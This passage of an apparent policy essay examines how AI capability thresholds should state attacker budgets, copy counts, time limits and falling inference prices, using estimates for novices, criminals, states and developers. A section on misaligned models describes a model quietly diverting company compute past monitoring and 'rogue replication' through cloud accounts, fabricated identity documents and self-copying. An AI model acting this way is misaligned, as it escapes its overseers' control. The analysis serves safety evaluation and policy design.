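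A threshold needs to state a time limit as well as a budget, because the same money can pay for many copies running briefly or a few running for longer. Zhang's example of a small criminal group has five members, a budget of $50,000 to $1 million, and between a day and a week to act. With $1 million and one week, the group would need about 550 copies to make its 6,000 attempts, compared with 42 over three months. For attacks on live networks, the time limit could be based on how long intruders go undetected, which was a median of 14 days in 2025, according to a figure Zhang takes from the security company Mandiant.

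States have far more money. RAND cites a US Defense Department budget of at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, and allegations that North Korea spends between $400 million and $800 million a year. According to RAND's definitions, the leading states can each carry out more than 100 standard operations a year. Under the table's assumptions, 100 such operations would occupy about 10,000 copies and cost at most $1 billion.

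Budget and copy count are therefore unlikely to stop a state. It may lack access to the best model and have to steal the weights or build its own. It also already employs experts, so the model may add less to what it can do. Zhang likewise says that anyone with deep knowledge of the subject needs only marginal help from a model.

Elicitation effort is the hardest value to set for a state, because much of it consists of things the developer doesn't have, such as a private collection of software flaws. RAND adds that states reuse the tools they build, so the full cost of developing an attack overstates the cost of the next one. According to NIST, one of the main difficulties in managing misuse is that a developer may be unable to simulate an attacker's resources, time, infrastructure or niche expertise.

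### A developer using its own model

A developer can run a model more than nearly all of these attackers could afford to, using computing capacity it already has. In 2024, RAND estimated that running a stolen model would cost less than $0.005 per thousand tokens. At that price, the syndicate's $1 million would buy 200 billion tokens. On Epoch AI's median estimate, OpenAI's models produced 19 trillion tokens a day in 2025, so the syndicate could buy about 1% of a day's output. The comparison is rough because it combines estimates for different models.

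A developer can also run far more copies of a model. The largest operation in RAND's scheme would need about 3,500 copies, while Anthropic has reported about 30,000 agents on one internal platform. A developer also has the people who know the model best, and it can retrain the model at will and run a version that doesn't refuse requests.

For thresholds about AI research, the main limit is probably the share of its fleet that the developer gives to research, rather than elicitation effort or the price of an attempt. A threshold that assumed a large customer's budget could leave a model below the line while the developer was using it on a much larger scale to automate research. The developer also knows its own allocation, so it has less excuse for omitting that figure than for omitting a criminal's budget.

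### A misaligned model

A misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developer didn't intend, would start inside the company with the compute that people had given it for other work. It would be limited by how much of that compute it could divert before anyone noticed. If it diverted 1% of a platform with 30,000 agents, it would have 300 copies, about three times as many as the standard state operation in the table.

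The customer's budget is therefore the wrong assumption again, and the developer's own research budget may be wrong too. If monitoring reliably caught any diversion above 0.01%, a model on the same platform could run only three copies undetected. A threshold for misaligned models could therefore assume a small amount of compute if the developer had good evidence that its monitoring worked. Without that evidence, it is more cautious to assume that the model could use all the compute allotted to it.

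A model outside the company would have to keep itself running. METR calls this threat rogue replication. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* divides the necessary abilities into stages and tests them separately. One test requires a model to open a cloud-computing account, and another requires it to pass an identity check with a fabricated document. Others involve copying a set of weights to another server, or creating copies that can copy themselves across a network. A model that fails any essential stage won't reach thousands of running copies, however much compute exists elsewhere.

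The research organisation Palisade has estimated how fast AI agents could copy themselves if the other stages posed no obstacle. According to the website Live in the Future, Palisade's simulator gives 13,000 replicas of Claude Opus 4.6 within twelve hours. Palisade presents this as an upper bound. In its experiments, Palisade told the agents to replicate, approved their commands automatically and gave them target machines with suitable chips. The experiments had no intrusion prevention system.

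If every replica goes on to make more, their number must double about every 53 minutes to reach 13,000 in twelve hours. If each doubling took four times as long, there would be only about 11 replicas after twelve hours. Palisade's figure is therefore of little use as an assumed number of copies, because modest obstacles could reduce it a thousandfold.

Hardware is another limit. RAND puts the weights of frontier models in the terabytes. Holding 5 terabytes of weights would take at least 63 Nvidia H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. At roughly $40,000 per chip, the price Zhang gives, they would cost about $2.5 million. Holding 13,000 separate copies of the weights would take about 820,000 chips, while Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 480,000 for running models in 2025. But many agents can share one copy, so the first agent would be by far the most expensive.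 Renting chips would also reduce the initial cost, and a smaller model would need fewer of them.

It is unclear how easily a model could obtain such hardware. Companies that rent out chips could try to stop it by checking who their customers are. But rented machines with eight H100s are ordinary commercial products, and a model that could pass identity checks might rent from many suppliers. It might also take over other people's machines.

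For the other actors, the number of copies is assumed before the test, but for a model outside anyone's control, it depends mostly on the model's abilities. If each copy earns more than it costs to run, the model can keep expanding until it runs out of chips or customers, or until somebody stops it, whereas if each copy earns less, even a thousand copies will eventually dwindle to none. A threshold for this threat could assume a small starting sum of money and a single working set of weights, and depend on whether the model could then cover its costs.

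### Should a threshold assume the strongest actor?

The simplest cautious rule would be to assume the strongest actor every time, since one demanding test would then cover everyone. Each of RAND's levels includes the abilities of those below it. If a model couldn't give a top-priority state operation the ability in question, it presumably couldn't give it to a crime syndicate either.

It would also trigger safeguards for abilities that few people could use. If each successful attack took $5 million of compute, only states and perhaps a handful of other groups could use the model to carry one out. Restricting what ordinary customers may ask the model would do little to prevent these attacks, since hardly any customers could afford one.

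A threshold also stops being informative if every new model crosses it. Zhang notes that, even after extensive tests, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Ruling out such help would have been even harder if the threshold had assumed the best-resourced states.

Part of the difficulty is the cost of testing. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. An attacker who can afford k attempts has an even chance of at least one success when

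(1 − p)<sup>k</sup> = 0.5

A tester who sees n failures and no successes can rule out that value of p with 95% confidence when

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms and dividing gives n ≈ 4.3k. So a tester who relies only on failed attempts has to spend about 4.3 times as much as the attacker, if attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. For one target, the tester would have to spend about $4,300 to match the amateur, $4.3 million to match the syndicate and $4.3 billion to match the top-priority state operation. A large developer could pay for the first two, but for the last it would have to extrapolate from partial successes and cheaper tests.

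Assuming a weak actor keeps the tests affordable but leaves out the largest operations, including the developer's own.

The better solution to this dilemma is to write separate thresholds for separate actors. Several frameworks already do this in part. For example, Anthropic's thresholds for known and novel weapons assume different actors. Google DeepMind reasons that the low- to medium-resourced actors who would gain most from help with weapons are unlikely to be capable of model theft at the level of RAND's third category. It can therefore consider how much protection against theft that threat requires without assuming that every attacker is a state.

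Separate thresholds also let a developer match the safeguard to the actor. The table gives one illustrative set, using the figures above.

| Actor | Resources the threshold could assume | Safeguard it could trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | a $100 monthly subscription for six months, with no added scaffold | filters on what the model will answer |
| Criminal group | $1 million over three months, with a purpose-built scaffold | checks on customers and detection of linked accounts |
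| State | $10 million over a year, with fine-tuning | stronger protection of the weights |
| Developer | a stated share of its chips, with its best elicitation | approval before large-scale internal use |
| Misaligned model | the compute it could divert, or a small starting sum outside | monitoring and limits on its access to chips |

Five thresholds might not require five times as much testing. If a developer measured how success rises with spending, it could compare the same results with several budgets. It would still need different elicitation for the novice and the state, and a separate test of the misaligned model's ability to obtain resources.

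The division between actors can also fail. If a state steals a model's weights and then leaks them, criminals can run the model without filters or customer checks. The state threshold would have to trigger its protections early enough to prevent this.

The developer of an open-weight model gives everyone the weights, so it can't apply one safeguard to novices and another to states. The decision to release then depends on the strongest actor who would still gain something important from the model. In its gpt-oss tests, OpenAI assumed a seven-figure computing budget, which falls between the budgets of the crime syndicate and the standard state operation in RAND's scheme. A state that could build an equally good model itself would gain less from the release.

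## How long does a stated budget stay valid as prices fall?

A stated budget can go out of date in a year or two, because a task that is too expensive for an attacker today may soon cost much less. Estimates of the yearly fall in price for a given level of AI performance range from less than twofold to about fiftyfold.

Suppose a threshold covers any model that gives an attacker with $10,000 an even chance of breaking into a company's network, and a particular model needs 10 billion tokens to do this. At $10 per million tokens, the attacker can afford only 1 billion, so the model is below the threshold. If the price falls to $1, the same budget buys all 10 billion, and the model is above the threshold with no change to its weights.

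A better scaffold has the same effect as a tenfold price drop if it lets the model do the job with a tenth of the tokens. Greater availability of hardware matters to attackers who have the money but are short of time. A group that needs to run 550 copies for a week can't do so if it can find chips for only 50.

As prices fall, a threshold of 1 billion tokens no longer matches what an attacker can afford, though an old test still shows what the tested model can do with that many tokens in that scaffold. A threshold of $10,000 still describes the attacker's budget, but the old test covers only part of what that money now buys.

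### Why the price estimates differ

The fastest estimated decline is in the price per token. In 2025, Epoch AI looked for the cheapest model that could match an earlier model's score on each of six benchmarks. The price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score, with a median of about 50-fold. For example, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. By December 2024, Phi 4, a small Microsoft model, scored higher than GPT-4 on a set of science questions and cost $0.12 per million tokens. Epoch AI warned that the steepest falls were recent and might not last.

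Reasoning models can be cheaper per token and still cost more per task because they use more tokens. Gundlach and colleagues therefore multiplied each model's prices by the tokens it used on a benchmark, which is one reason they estimate a decline of only 5- to 10-fold a year. They also had more models to compare and left out the years before April 2024, when prices may have fallen unusually fast. On GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, they estimated a decline of 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest.

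Epoch AI's newer figure, a 13-fold fall per year, comes from Roodman (2026), *The plunging price of thought*, which tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks. Costs fall more slowly as a capability gets older. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports that they fall about 66% a quarter when a score is new and 32% a quarter after two years, or about 75-fold and 5-fold a year. Studies may therefore disagree partly because they follow capabilities of different ages. Thresholds usually concern new capabilities, so the faster rate may be the better guide, though the slowdown was pronounced on only three of the five benchmarks.

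*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a much slower fall. Zhu estimated the change in list prices per token across the models on sale, using benchmark scores to hold capability constant. Prices fell about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold, from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from 10% to 59%. Starting the window a month later lowers the estimate to 35%, and adding August 2026 raises it to 52%, although the August prices came from a different source. Zhu's price index didn't fall at all between January and July 2026.

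Zhu's data don't establish any fall in the cost of completed tasks. This is weak evidence against Epoch AI's figure, because the token counts came from a single measurement in mid-2026 and the data covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier. Zhu's main index also averages over models at all prices, while an attacker would look for the cheapest one that works. A price per token misses savings from using fewer tokens, which can be large. According to Epoch AI, scoring about 27% on FrontierMath took 43 million output tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. The cost fell only about threefold because GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive.

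Nearly all of these price falls come from new models replacing old ones. Zhu found that the list prices of models already on sale fell only about 7% a year. A developer estimating when its existing model will cross a threshold therefore needs a slower rate of price decline than one estimating when any model will make the ability affordable.

### From $1 million to $10,000

If a task costs C₀ today and the cost falls by a factor of r each year, it reaches C₁ after

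t = ln(C₀ / C₁) / ln r

years. The table shows how long a $1 million task takes to reach $10,000, the budget of RAND's opportunistic professional. The last row uses the long-run fall in the cost of computing, which Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, put at a sixth of the speed of the fall in AI prices.

| Estimate | Yearly fall | Years to reach $10,000 |
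|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, price per token | 50-fold | 1.2 |
| Roodman, cost of a benchmark score | 13-fold | 1.8 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, upper figure | 10-fold | 2.0 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, lower figure | 5-fold | 2.9 |
| Zhu, list price per token | 1.7-fold | 9 |
| Computing alone | 1.5-fold | 11 |

The calculation assumes that prices keep falling at the same rate, that inference accounts for almost all of the task's cost, and that the attacker can use the cheaper model despite its safeguards. It also assumes, perhaps too pessimistically, that the price of a dangerous task falls as fast as the price of a benchmark score. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* points out that GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice exam. Developers also have good commercial reasons to make cheap models do well on popular tests. A small model that answers science questions for a fraction of a cent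 may still be unable to complete a 15-hour attack on a network at any price.

If prices stall, the cost takes longer to fall to an attacker's budget. If it falls tenfold in the first year, stays at $100,000 for two years, and then resumes falling at the same rate, it reaches $10,000 after four years instead of two. If it never falls again, an attacker with $10,000 can never pay it. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that prices for the cheapest class of models halved every 1.1 years, while prices for flagship models showed almost no steady trend.

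Prices also tend to fall in steps. On some of Epoch AI's benchmarks, costs stayed flat for a long time and then dropped suddenly, according to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zekada benzeri görülmemiş ucuzlama rallisi*. In Zhu's index, half of the total change came from two months in which new models arrived. A task is therefore more likely to become affordable when somebody releases a cheap new model than on the date the formula gives.

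While the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen, the cost of running the most capable models on benchmarks has risen 3- to 18-fold a year, according to Gundlach and colleagues, because these models are larger and reason for longer. A developer that keeps its test budget fixed in dollars may miss an ability that first appears at a high price but may be cheap two years later.

### Expiry dates, indexes and retests

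The simplest remedy is to date the budget. A threshold could assume an attacker with "$10,000 at January 2027 prices" and require the developer to review that assumption within a year. The date lets outsiders see when the assumption has expired, though it doesn't adjust the budget for falling prices.

A developer could instead index the budget so that the token allowance rises automatically as prices fall, but choosing the index is difficult. If $10,000 buys 1 billion tokens today, the allowance after two years would be about 1.15 billion using Zhu's figure for models already on sale, 2.8 billion using Zhu's quality-adjusted figure, and 169 billion using Epoch AI's 13-fold annual rate.

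For a test of one existing model, the sensible index is the cost of running that model. Epoch AI's rate includes the gains from switching to newer models, so it would greatly overstate how many of the old model's tokens an attacker could buy. But a developer that used this slower index couldn't conclude that the ability would stay out of reach, because a newer model might provide it for less.

Quality-adjusted indexes also depend on which benchmarks they use. Zhu flagged six of the ten benchmarks that anchor the capability scale because their results looked consistent with models having seen the questions in training. Removing those six left the ranking of models almost unchanged, but under one common statistical correction it reduced the estimated yearly price fall from 53% to 30%. If a safeguard depended on such an index, whether the developer had to apply it could depend on which benchmarks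 were judged to be contaminated.

The EU's Code of Practice ties the elicitation required of testers to what misusers could achieve, so the standard rises as misusers can afford more. But the Code has no index for tracking this change and leaves testers to notice it.

Unlike indexing, retesting at fixed intervals can also detect the effect of better scaffolds. A developer could rerun its most important tests every six months with the best current tools and whatever the assumed budget then buys. Testers could also take longer after a model's release than before its launch. Outside testers sometimes get only days with a new model instead of weeks, and often share a single connection with usage limits, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). However, the article also reports that large security tests are becoming prohibitively expensive.

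A retest can come too late, however, if the model crosses the threshold a month after the previous test. The developer can prevent this by adding a safety margin, which means testing with more than the assumed budget. If costs fall by a factor of r each year and the next test is T years away, the test budget has to be at least r<sup>T</sup> times the assumed budget.

| Yearly fall | Margin for 3 months | For 6 months | For 1 year | For 2 years |
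|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 1.5 | 2.2 | 5 | 25 |
| 13-fold | 1.9 | 3.6 | 13 | 169 |
| 50-fold | 2.7 | 7.1 | 50 | 2,500 |

If the developer retests every six months, a margin of about seven times would cover the fastest of these rates. Without retests, covering two years at that rate would need a margin of 2,500 times. Combining a modest margin with regular retests is therefore much cheaper than running one very large test. These margins cover only falling costs, so a developer would need a larger one to allow for a sudden improvement in scaffolds.

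The margin also multiplies the cost of ruling out an ability. A tester who relies only on failed attempts has to spend about 4.3 times as much as the attacker. A sevenfold margin raises that to 30 times the attacker's budget for each target, or about $300,000 for the opportunistic professional and $30 million for a crime syndicate with $1 million. A developer could afford to test a few important targets at $300,000 each. For the syndicate, the developer would probably have to estimate results beyond the largest budget it tested.

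### Extrapolating the capability curve

In *Safety Evals Should Project Test-Time Compute*, a May 2026 post on Hugging Face's blog, Cerruti proposes making such estimates a normal part of safety testing. He argues that attackers will spend heavily on inference when the likely payoff justifies it, and that they will adapt, for example by using other models to improve their attacks. He therefore says developers should assess the risk at several levels of attacker effort and state the conditions under which each safety claim applies. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Brown likewise proposed updating preparedness frameworks to account for realistic use of large amounts of compute.

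Suppose a model succeeds at a task 10% of the time with $100, 20% with $1,000 and 30% with $10,000. If each tenfold increase in spending keeps adding ten percentage points, the model reaches 50% at $1 million. If the cost of running the model also falls tenfold each year, an attacker with $10,000 would reach 50% in two years.

This forecast remains useful despite moderate errors in the slope. If the true gain is eight points per tenfold increase, reaching 50% costs about $3.2 million instead of $1 million, but this delays the attacker by only six months. An error in the shape of the curve is much more serious.

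If the curve levels off at 35%, the attacker never reaches 50%, however cheap tokens become, and the developer will have prepared for something that doesn't happen. A developer that sees the plateau during testing may reasonably conclude that falling prices don't matter for this model. But McFadyen and colleagues warn that an apparent plateau may come from a time or step limit. Better scaffolds could also remove a real plateau. AISI reports that in hacking tests before November 2025, extra budget rarely helped because many models lost track of their work or couldn't recover from mistakes. A scaffold that keeps better records might reduce some of those weaknesses.

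A late jump causes the opposite error. If a task can't be done in fewer than 30 million tokens, as seems to be true of AISI's simulated attack The Last Ones, every test below that budget scores zero. A straight line through those zeros predicts failure at every larger budget too. Recording how many of the 32 steps the model completes would give some warning, as long as the later steps aren't much harder than the earlier ones.

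*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) addresses the related problem of predicting how often a model will do something that almost never appears in a small test. It forecasts the behaviour at a larger scale from the queries most likely to produce it, instead of from the average over all queries. Testers of dangerous capabilities could similarly focus mainly on the attempts that came closest to success.

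Extrapolation is most useful for deciding where to test next. If the curve suggests the model will cross the threshold within a year, the developer can pay for a few test attempts at the higher budget. A forecast that the model will stay below the threshold deserves less trust, because the data would not show a jump in performance beyond the tested range.

### Open weights

Expiry dates and retests are useful for a closed model because the developer can still restrict or withdraw it. The developer can't withdraw an open-weight model after release, so it has to make the whole judgement beforehand and allow for falling prices over the years people are likely to keep using the model.

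For gpt-oss, OpenAI assumed an attacker with a seven-figure budget, and its conclusion was about what such an attacker could do in 2025. The same money buys more computation each year, and people can keep retraining the model and building better scaffolds for it.

The cost of running a fixed set of weights probably falls much more slowly than 13-fold a year, since nobody is replacing the model with a better one. Suppose an open-weight model can do a dangerous task for $1 million. If the price of computing falls 1.5-fold each year, the task will still cost about $300,000 after three years. A scaffold that cuts token use tenfold would reduce that to about $30,000, and somebody could publish one at any time. So for open weights, improvements in elicitation may matter more than prices, and they are harder to forecast.

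A developer could reply that by then its old model will hardly matter, because newer models will do the same task for less. If prices fall tenfold each year, the task would cost $1,000 on the cheapest capable model after three years. But if that model is closed and its safeguards work, the attacker can't use it for the task and may still prefer the old open one. The reply is stronger if other developers also release capable open models, and Gundlach and colleagues note that open models have trailed the frontier by a few months to a year. Each developer's release would then add less risk, but if every developer reasons this way, the ability will still become available to everyone.

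Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues that falling prices make "the open-model threat" smaller than it appears, since frontier models are also becoming cheaper at any given level of performance. This makes sense for competition, because a customer has less reason to switch to an open model if a closed one costs little. It is much less reassuring about misuse, because someone who wants help that closed models refuse to give doesn't benefit from their lower prices and will choose the cheapest model that nobody can stop her from using.

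## How could a threshold be worded, and what does each wording cost?

A developer can put numerical limits into a threshold, compare the model's cost with a person's, set several levels, or limit expected harm directly. It can also leave the resources to be specified in the test protocol, as most developers do now. Under every wording someone has to decide what resources to assume, but the wordings differ in who decides, when, and how easily an outsider can check the decision.

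A hypothetical example makes the wordings easier to compare. Testers let a model attack a large set of well-defended company networks, and count a network as a success if any attempt gets in. The table shows how the results depend on the total amount spent attacking each network.

| Spending per network | $100 | $1,000 | $10,000 | $100,000 | $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of networks broken into | 2% | 12% | 35% | 60% | 75% |

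Professional human testers would charge $50,000 per network and get into half the networks. Here are five ways to word a threshold for this ability, with the verdict under each.

| Wording | Specimen sentence | Is the model above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified ability | "The model can break into well-defended company networks without human help." | It depends on the test protocol |
| Numerical limits | "The model breaks into at least half of the networks with $10,000, 50 attempts, two copies and three weeks for each." | No, it breaks into 35% |
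| Human-cost comparison | "The model breaks into as many networks as a professional team, at no greater cost." | Yes, for about $40,000 each |
| Tiers | "Level 1 applies if the model breaks into half of the networks for $1 million each, Level 2 for $100,000 and Level 3 for $10,000." | It is at Level 2 |
| Risk threshold | "The model would add more than $100 million a year to the expected damage from break-ins." | It depends on how many attackers there are |

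### An unqualified ability

Under this wording, whether a model crosses the threshold depends on the test protocol. Testers would report a 12% success rate for this model with a budget of $1,000 per network and 60% with $100,000.

Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, collects criticisms of loose definitions. One is that reasonable observers could disagree about what "meaningfully improved assistance" meant in OpenAI's first framework. Pistillo also cites British government guidance, which recommends thresholds specific enough that observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met them.

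Loose wording lets a developer declare the threshold crossed when testers see a worrying partial success, without waiting for a particular score. But the developer can use the same freedom to judge that the model is still below the threshold. A threshold could allow only the cautious use by stating the point at which the developer must act and letting it act sooner for any reason.

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies whose models are behind the frontier, makes the wording more specific but doesn't set a budget. The developer must find a task that requires the ability and show that the model "robustly" can't do it before concluding that the model lacks the ability. That means trying as hard as a malicious actor with the model's weights and code might, using fine-tuning, good tools, the best available scaffold and possibly several agents. The developer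 repeats the process at least every six months.

This wording rules out a careless test but doesn't specify the malicious actor's budget, which could be $1,000 or $1 million. METR partly addresses this in its template by asking the developer to measure how performance changes with more elicitation effort.

### Breaking an ability into smaller ones

Pistillo would replace today's capability thresholds with a standard list of "precursory capabilities", smaller skills a model needs before it can have the dangerous ability. For a network attack, these might include finding a flaw, turning it into a working exploit and moving from one machine to the next. Standards bodies would agree on the list, and developers would commit to safeguards for particular skills on it.

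Testing a small skill usually costs less than testing a whole attack, and it can give a warning while the model still scores zero on the whole attack. But Pistillo acknowledges that researchers may not understand capabilities well enough to write an accurate list of these skills, and that experts may never agree on one. An international standard usually takes about three years, and the models would have changed by then. Pistillo suggests starting with the skills experts do agree on, settling a first version within an industry body and letting the standards organisations improve it.

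Wording a threshold in terms of smaller skills defines the ability more clearly, but the threshold still needs to state what resources an attacker may use. Whether a model "can turn a crash into a working exploit" may depend on whether it has a million tokens or a billion. Attackers can also supply a missing skill themselves. If a criminal group already knows how to move through a network, it may need a model only to find the way in.

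### Numerical limits

If the definition includes numbers, two testers who use the same networks and similar scaffolds should usually reach the same verdict, and readers can see whether a test stopped too early. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts which qualities thresholds should have. The experts generally agreed that thresholds should be future-proof, account for uncertainty and be verifiable by outsiders. Schuett and colleagues also asked whether thresholds should be quantitative, but they don't list this among the points of general agreement.

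A common worry is that developers will manipulate their results to stay just under the threshold. Suppose a slightly better model breaks into 52% of the networks for $10,000, and the threshold uses the developer's own list prices. If the developer doubled its prices, the same budget would buy half as many tokens. Near this budget, a tenfold cut in spending lowers the score by about 23 percentage points, so halving the tokens would lower it by about seven, to 45%, which is below the threshold. The developer could also choose a poor scaffold, or train the model to do badly on the kind of network in the test.

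Developers can do most of this without numerical limits too. Under the unqualified wording, a developer can test with a smaller budget instead of changing its prices. Written limits leave it fewer choices and make the remaining ones easier to question. The threshold could also fix the price as of a given date, and outside testers could use networks that the developer has never seen.

Including numbers can also make a threshold look more precise than the evidence supports. If a model breaks into 10 of 20 networks, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 27% to 73%. Evidence about attackers is even less exact, and nobody could show that $10,000 is a better assumption than $8,000 or $15,000. But a developer that leaves the figure out of its definition still has to use one in its tests. Somewhat arbitrary limits can work if the threshold includes a rule for results that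 don't clearly show whether a model has crossed it.

### Definitions that already state resources

Some forecasters already define AI milestones with numerical limits. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, predicts when a company will have a "superhuman coder". To meet the definition, the company must be able to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, using 5% of its compute. On average, each agent must finish coding tasks for AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

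The 5% limits the total budget, so a company can't meet the definition by stopping all its other work. The number of agents sets N, and the speed sets the elapsed time. Speed means how fast agents finish tasks, so an agent that writes 30 times as fast but repeatedly has to start again doesn't qualify.

A company with 1,000 research engineers would have to run 30,000 agents, each on no more than 1/600,000 of the company's compute. If the company doubled its compute, each agent could use twice as much, and an unchanged model might then meet the definition. Hiring more engineers would make the definition harder to meet, because the company would have to run more agents. The definition doesn't specify how much elicitation effort to assume.

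AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a later forecast from the group behind AI 2027, uses the "Automated Coder" as its main coding milestone. This milestone keeps the 5% limit but drops both factors of 30. An Automated Coder only has to be as productive by itself as all of a project's human coders would be without AI.

Removing those two numbers could make a large difference. Lifland estimated that, at the 2024 rate of progress, it would take about seven months (80% interval: one to 48) to get from a model that can do the work at human cost and speed to one that allows 30 times as many agents at 30 times the speed. These estimates rely heavily on intuition, but they show how much the date a threshold is reached can depend on resources when the skill stays the same.

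The AI Futures Project also has a milestone that includes preparation. Its "Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI" could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. It needn't automate all of these jobs at once, but half of the country's AI compute must be enough to automate any tenth of them. "The resources of a large technology company" is a rough description of elicitation effort, but it is more useful to a tester than what most safety thresholds provide.

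### Cost relative to human labour

If success rises steadily between the measured points, the hypothetical model needs about $40,000 per network to match the professional team's 50% success rate. The team charges $50,000, so the model is above the threshold. Google DeepMind and Anthropic use comparisons like this for automated research.

This wording doesn't need a separate limit on copies, and it partly adjusts to changes in price. If running the model becomes cheaper while salaries don't change, the model can cross the threshold even if the wording stays the same.

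Whether the model crosses the threshold depends on which people the developer compares it with. If an equally good team charged $30,000, the model would be below the threshold. If the threshold let the model cost five times as much as people, as Anthropic's research threshold does, the model would be above it with either team. A larger problem is that some attackers can't hire such people at any price, and some attacks may be beyond any human team. A comparison with human labour therefore suits research, where the developer already pays people to do the work, better than it suits misuse.

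Ngo (2023) uses human time instead of money for the comparison in *Clarifying and predicting AGI*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, an AI that can do most of what people can do. Ngo calls a system a t-AGI if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t. A one-hour AGI might have to diagnose a patient or write a short article, while a one-month AGI might have to write a large piece of software.

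Ngo extends this to a (t,n)-AGI, which beats any group of n humans working together on tasks for time t. When he thinks about superintelligence, he typically has in mind a (one year, eight billion)-AGI.

Both numbers describe the humans. Ngo deliberately leaves out how many copies of the AI run and for how long. He suggests that a principled measure would be the share of the world's compute the system needs, but he expects this will rarely matter, because a system that can do a task at all will almost always need only a negligible share.

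Recent results are consistent with that expectation. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against AISI's Zero Energy range cost $168, which buys a negligible share of the world's compute. But a misuse threshold concerns people who have far less compute than the whole world does. The cost of an attack largely determines how many criminals could carry it out, yet Ngo's measure hardly distinguishes an attack that costs $168 from one that costs $168,000.

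### Dollars, tokens, operations or hours

A limit on resources also needs a unit, and some units lose their meaning when the model, the price or the hardware changes.

| Unit | If the model changes | If prices fall | If hardware improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars | still comparable | the limit buys more | the limit usually buys more |
| Tokens | a token may cost more or achieve more | no change | no change |
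| Arithmetic operations | same arithmetic, but possibly better results | no change | little change |
| Hours of running time | speeds differ | no change | each hour buys more work |
| Hours of human work | no change | no change | no change |

A threshold could state its compute limit in arithmetic operations, which laws already use to count training compute. Parameters are the numbers that make up a model, and a common approximation is that the model performs two operations per token for each parameter it uses. A limit of 10<sup>19</sup> operations would therefore allow about 50 million tokens from a model that uses 100 billion parameters, but only about 12.5 million from one that uses 400 billion. Companies often keep their parameter counts secret, so outsiders couldn't check such a limit.

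Hours of human work stay the same under every change in the table because they measure the task's length, not the resources the model uses. Two tasks of the same length can also differ greatly in difficulty. A commenter on Ngo's post said that summarising a 10,000-page book and inventing a new kind of laser sensor might each take a person a month, but expected the summary to be far easier for a language model.

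Forecasters also disagree about how many hours of human work correspond to a given ability. Lifland's median estimate of the time horizon a superhuman coder would need on METR's kind of tasks was ten years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic's median was six weeks. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) suggests that time horizon is "too poorly defined" to settle how quickly its growth speeds up. In the AI Futures Project's model, changing the assumption about that speed-up could move the arrival of an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

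Dollars are probably the best unit for an attacker's budget, because they describe what the attacker has and allow for differences between models. A dollar figure needs a date, since the same amount buys more computation each year. Tokens are better for the test protocol, because another tester can repeat a 50-million-token run exactly even after prices change, when $500 would buy a different number of tokens.

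### Tiers on a capability curve

A threshold with several tiers uses more of the capability curve than a single limit does. The hypothetical model reaches a 50% success rate at $40,000 per network, so it has passed the $100,000 line for Level 2 but not the $10,000 line for Level 3. A fourfold fall in cost would take it to Level 3, so the developer can prepare the safeguards in advance. The levels could also match the budgets of different attackers.

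Tiers may also weaken the incentive to tune results. With a single threshold, a small change in score can decide whether all the safeguards apply. Three tiers give the developer more thresholds to stay under, but less to gain from staying under each one.

The drawback is the cost of measuring the curve. One set of runs is enough, but it could cost up to $20 million for 20 networks with a limit of $1 million each. It would cost at most $2 million with a limit of $100,000, and at most $200,000 with a limit of $10,000, so most of the expense comes from the last tenfold increase in the limit.

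A developer can avoid some of this by testing the smallest budget first. If the model breaks into half of the networks for $10,000 each, Level 3 applies and the developer can stop testing. A weaker model is more expensive to test, because the testers must keep raising the budget to find out whether any level applies. METR's template would save money by screening models with cheap benchmarks and requiring more thorough tests only for those that score too high.

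Schuett and colleagues found no agreement among experts on how many tiers there should be. Several experts said it depends on the circumstances. For every extra tier, the developer has to choose another budget and attach a different safeguard.

### A limit on expected harm

A risk threshold doesn't have to specify one attacker's budget, because it adds up the harm from all of them. If there are nᵢ attackers with budget Bᵢ, each attacks one network a year, and a break-in causes average damage D, then

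expected yearly damage = D × Σ nᵢ S(Bᵢ)

where S(Bᵢ) is the model's success rate with that budget and Σ means adding up over every kind of attacker.

Suppose 200 small criminal groups could spend $1,000 each and 20 larger ones could spend $100,000 each. Suppose also that none would succeed without the model, and that each break-in causes $2 million of damage. The small groups would break into 24 networks a year (12% of 200) and the larger ones into 12 (60% of 20), causing $72 million of damage, which is below the $100 million threshold. With 2,000 small groups the damage would be $504 million, and with only 20 small groups it would be about $29 million.

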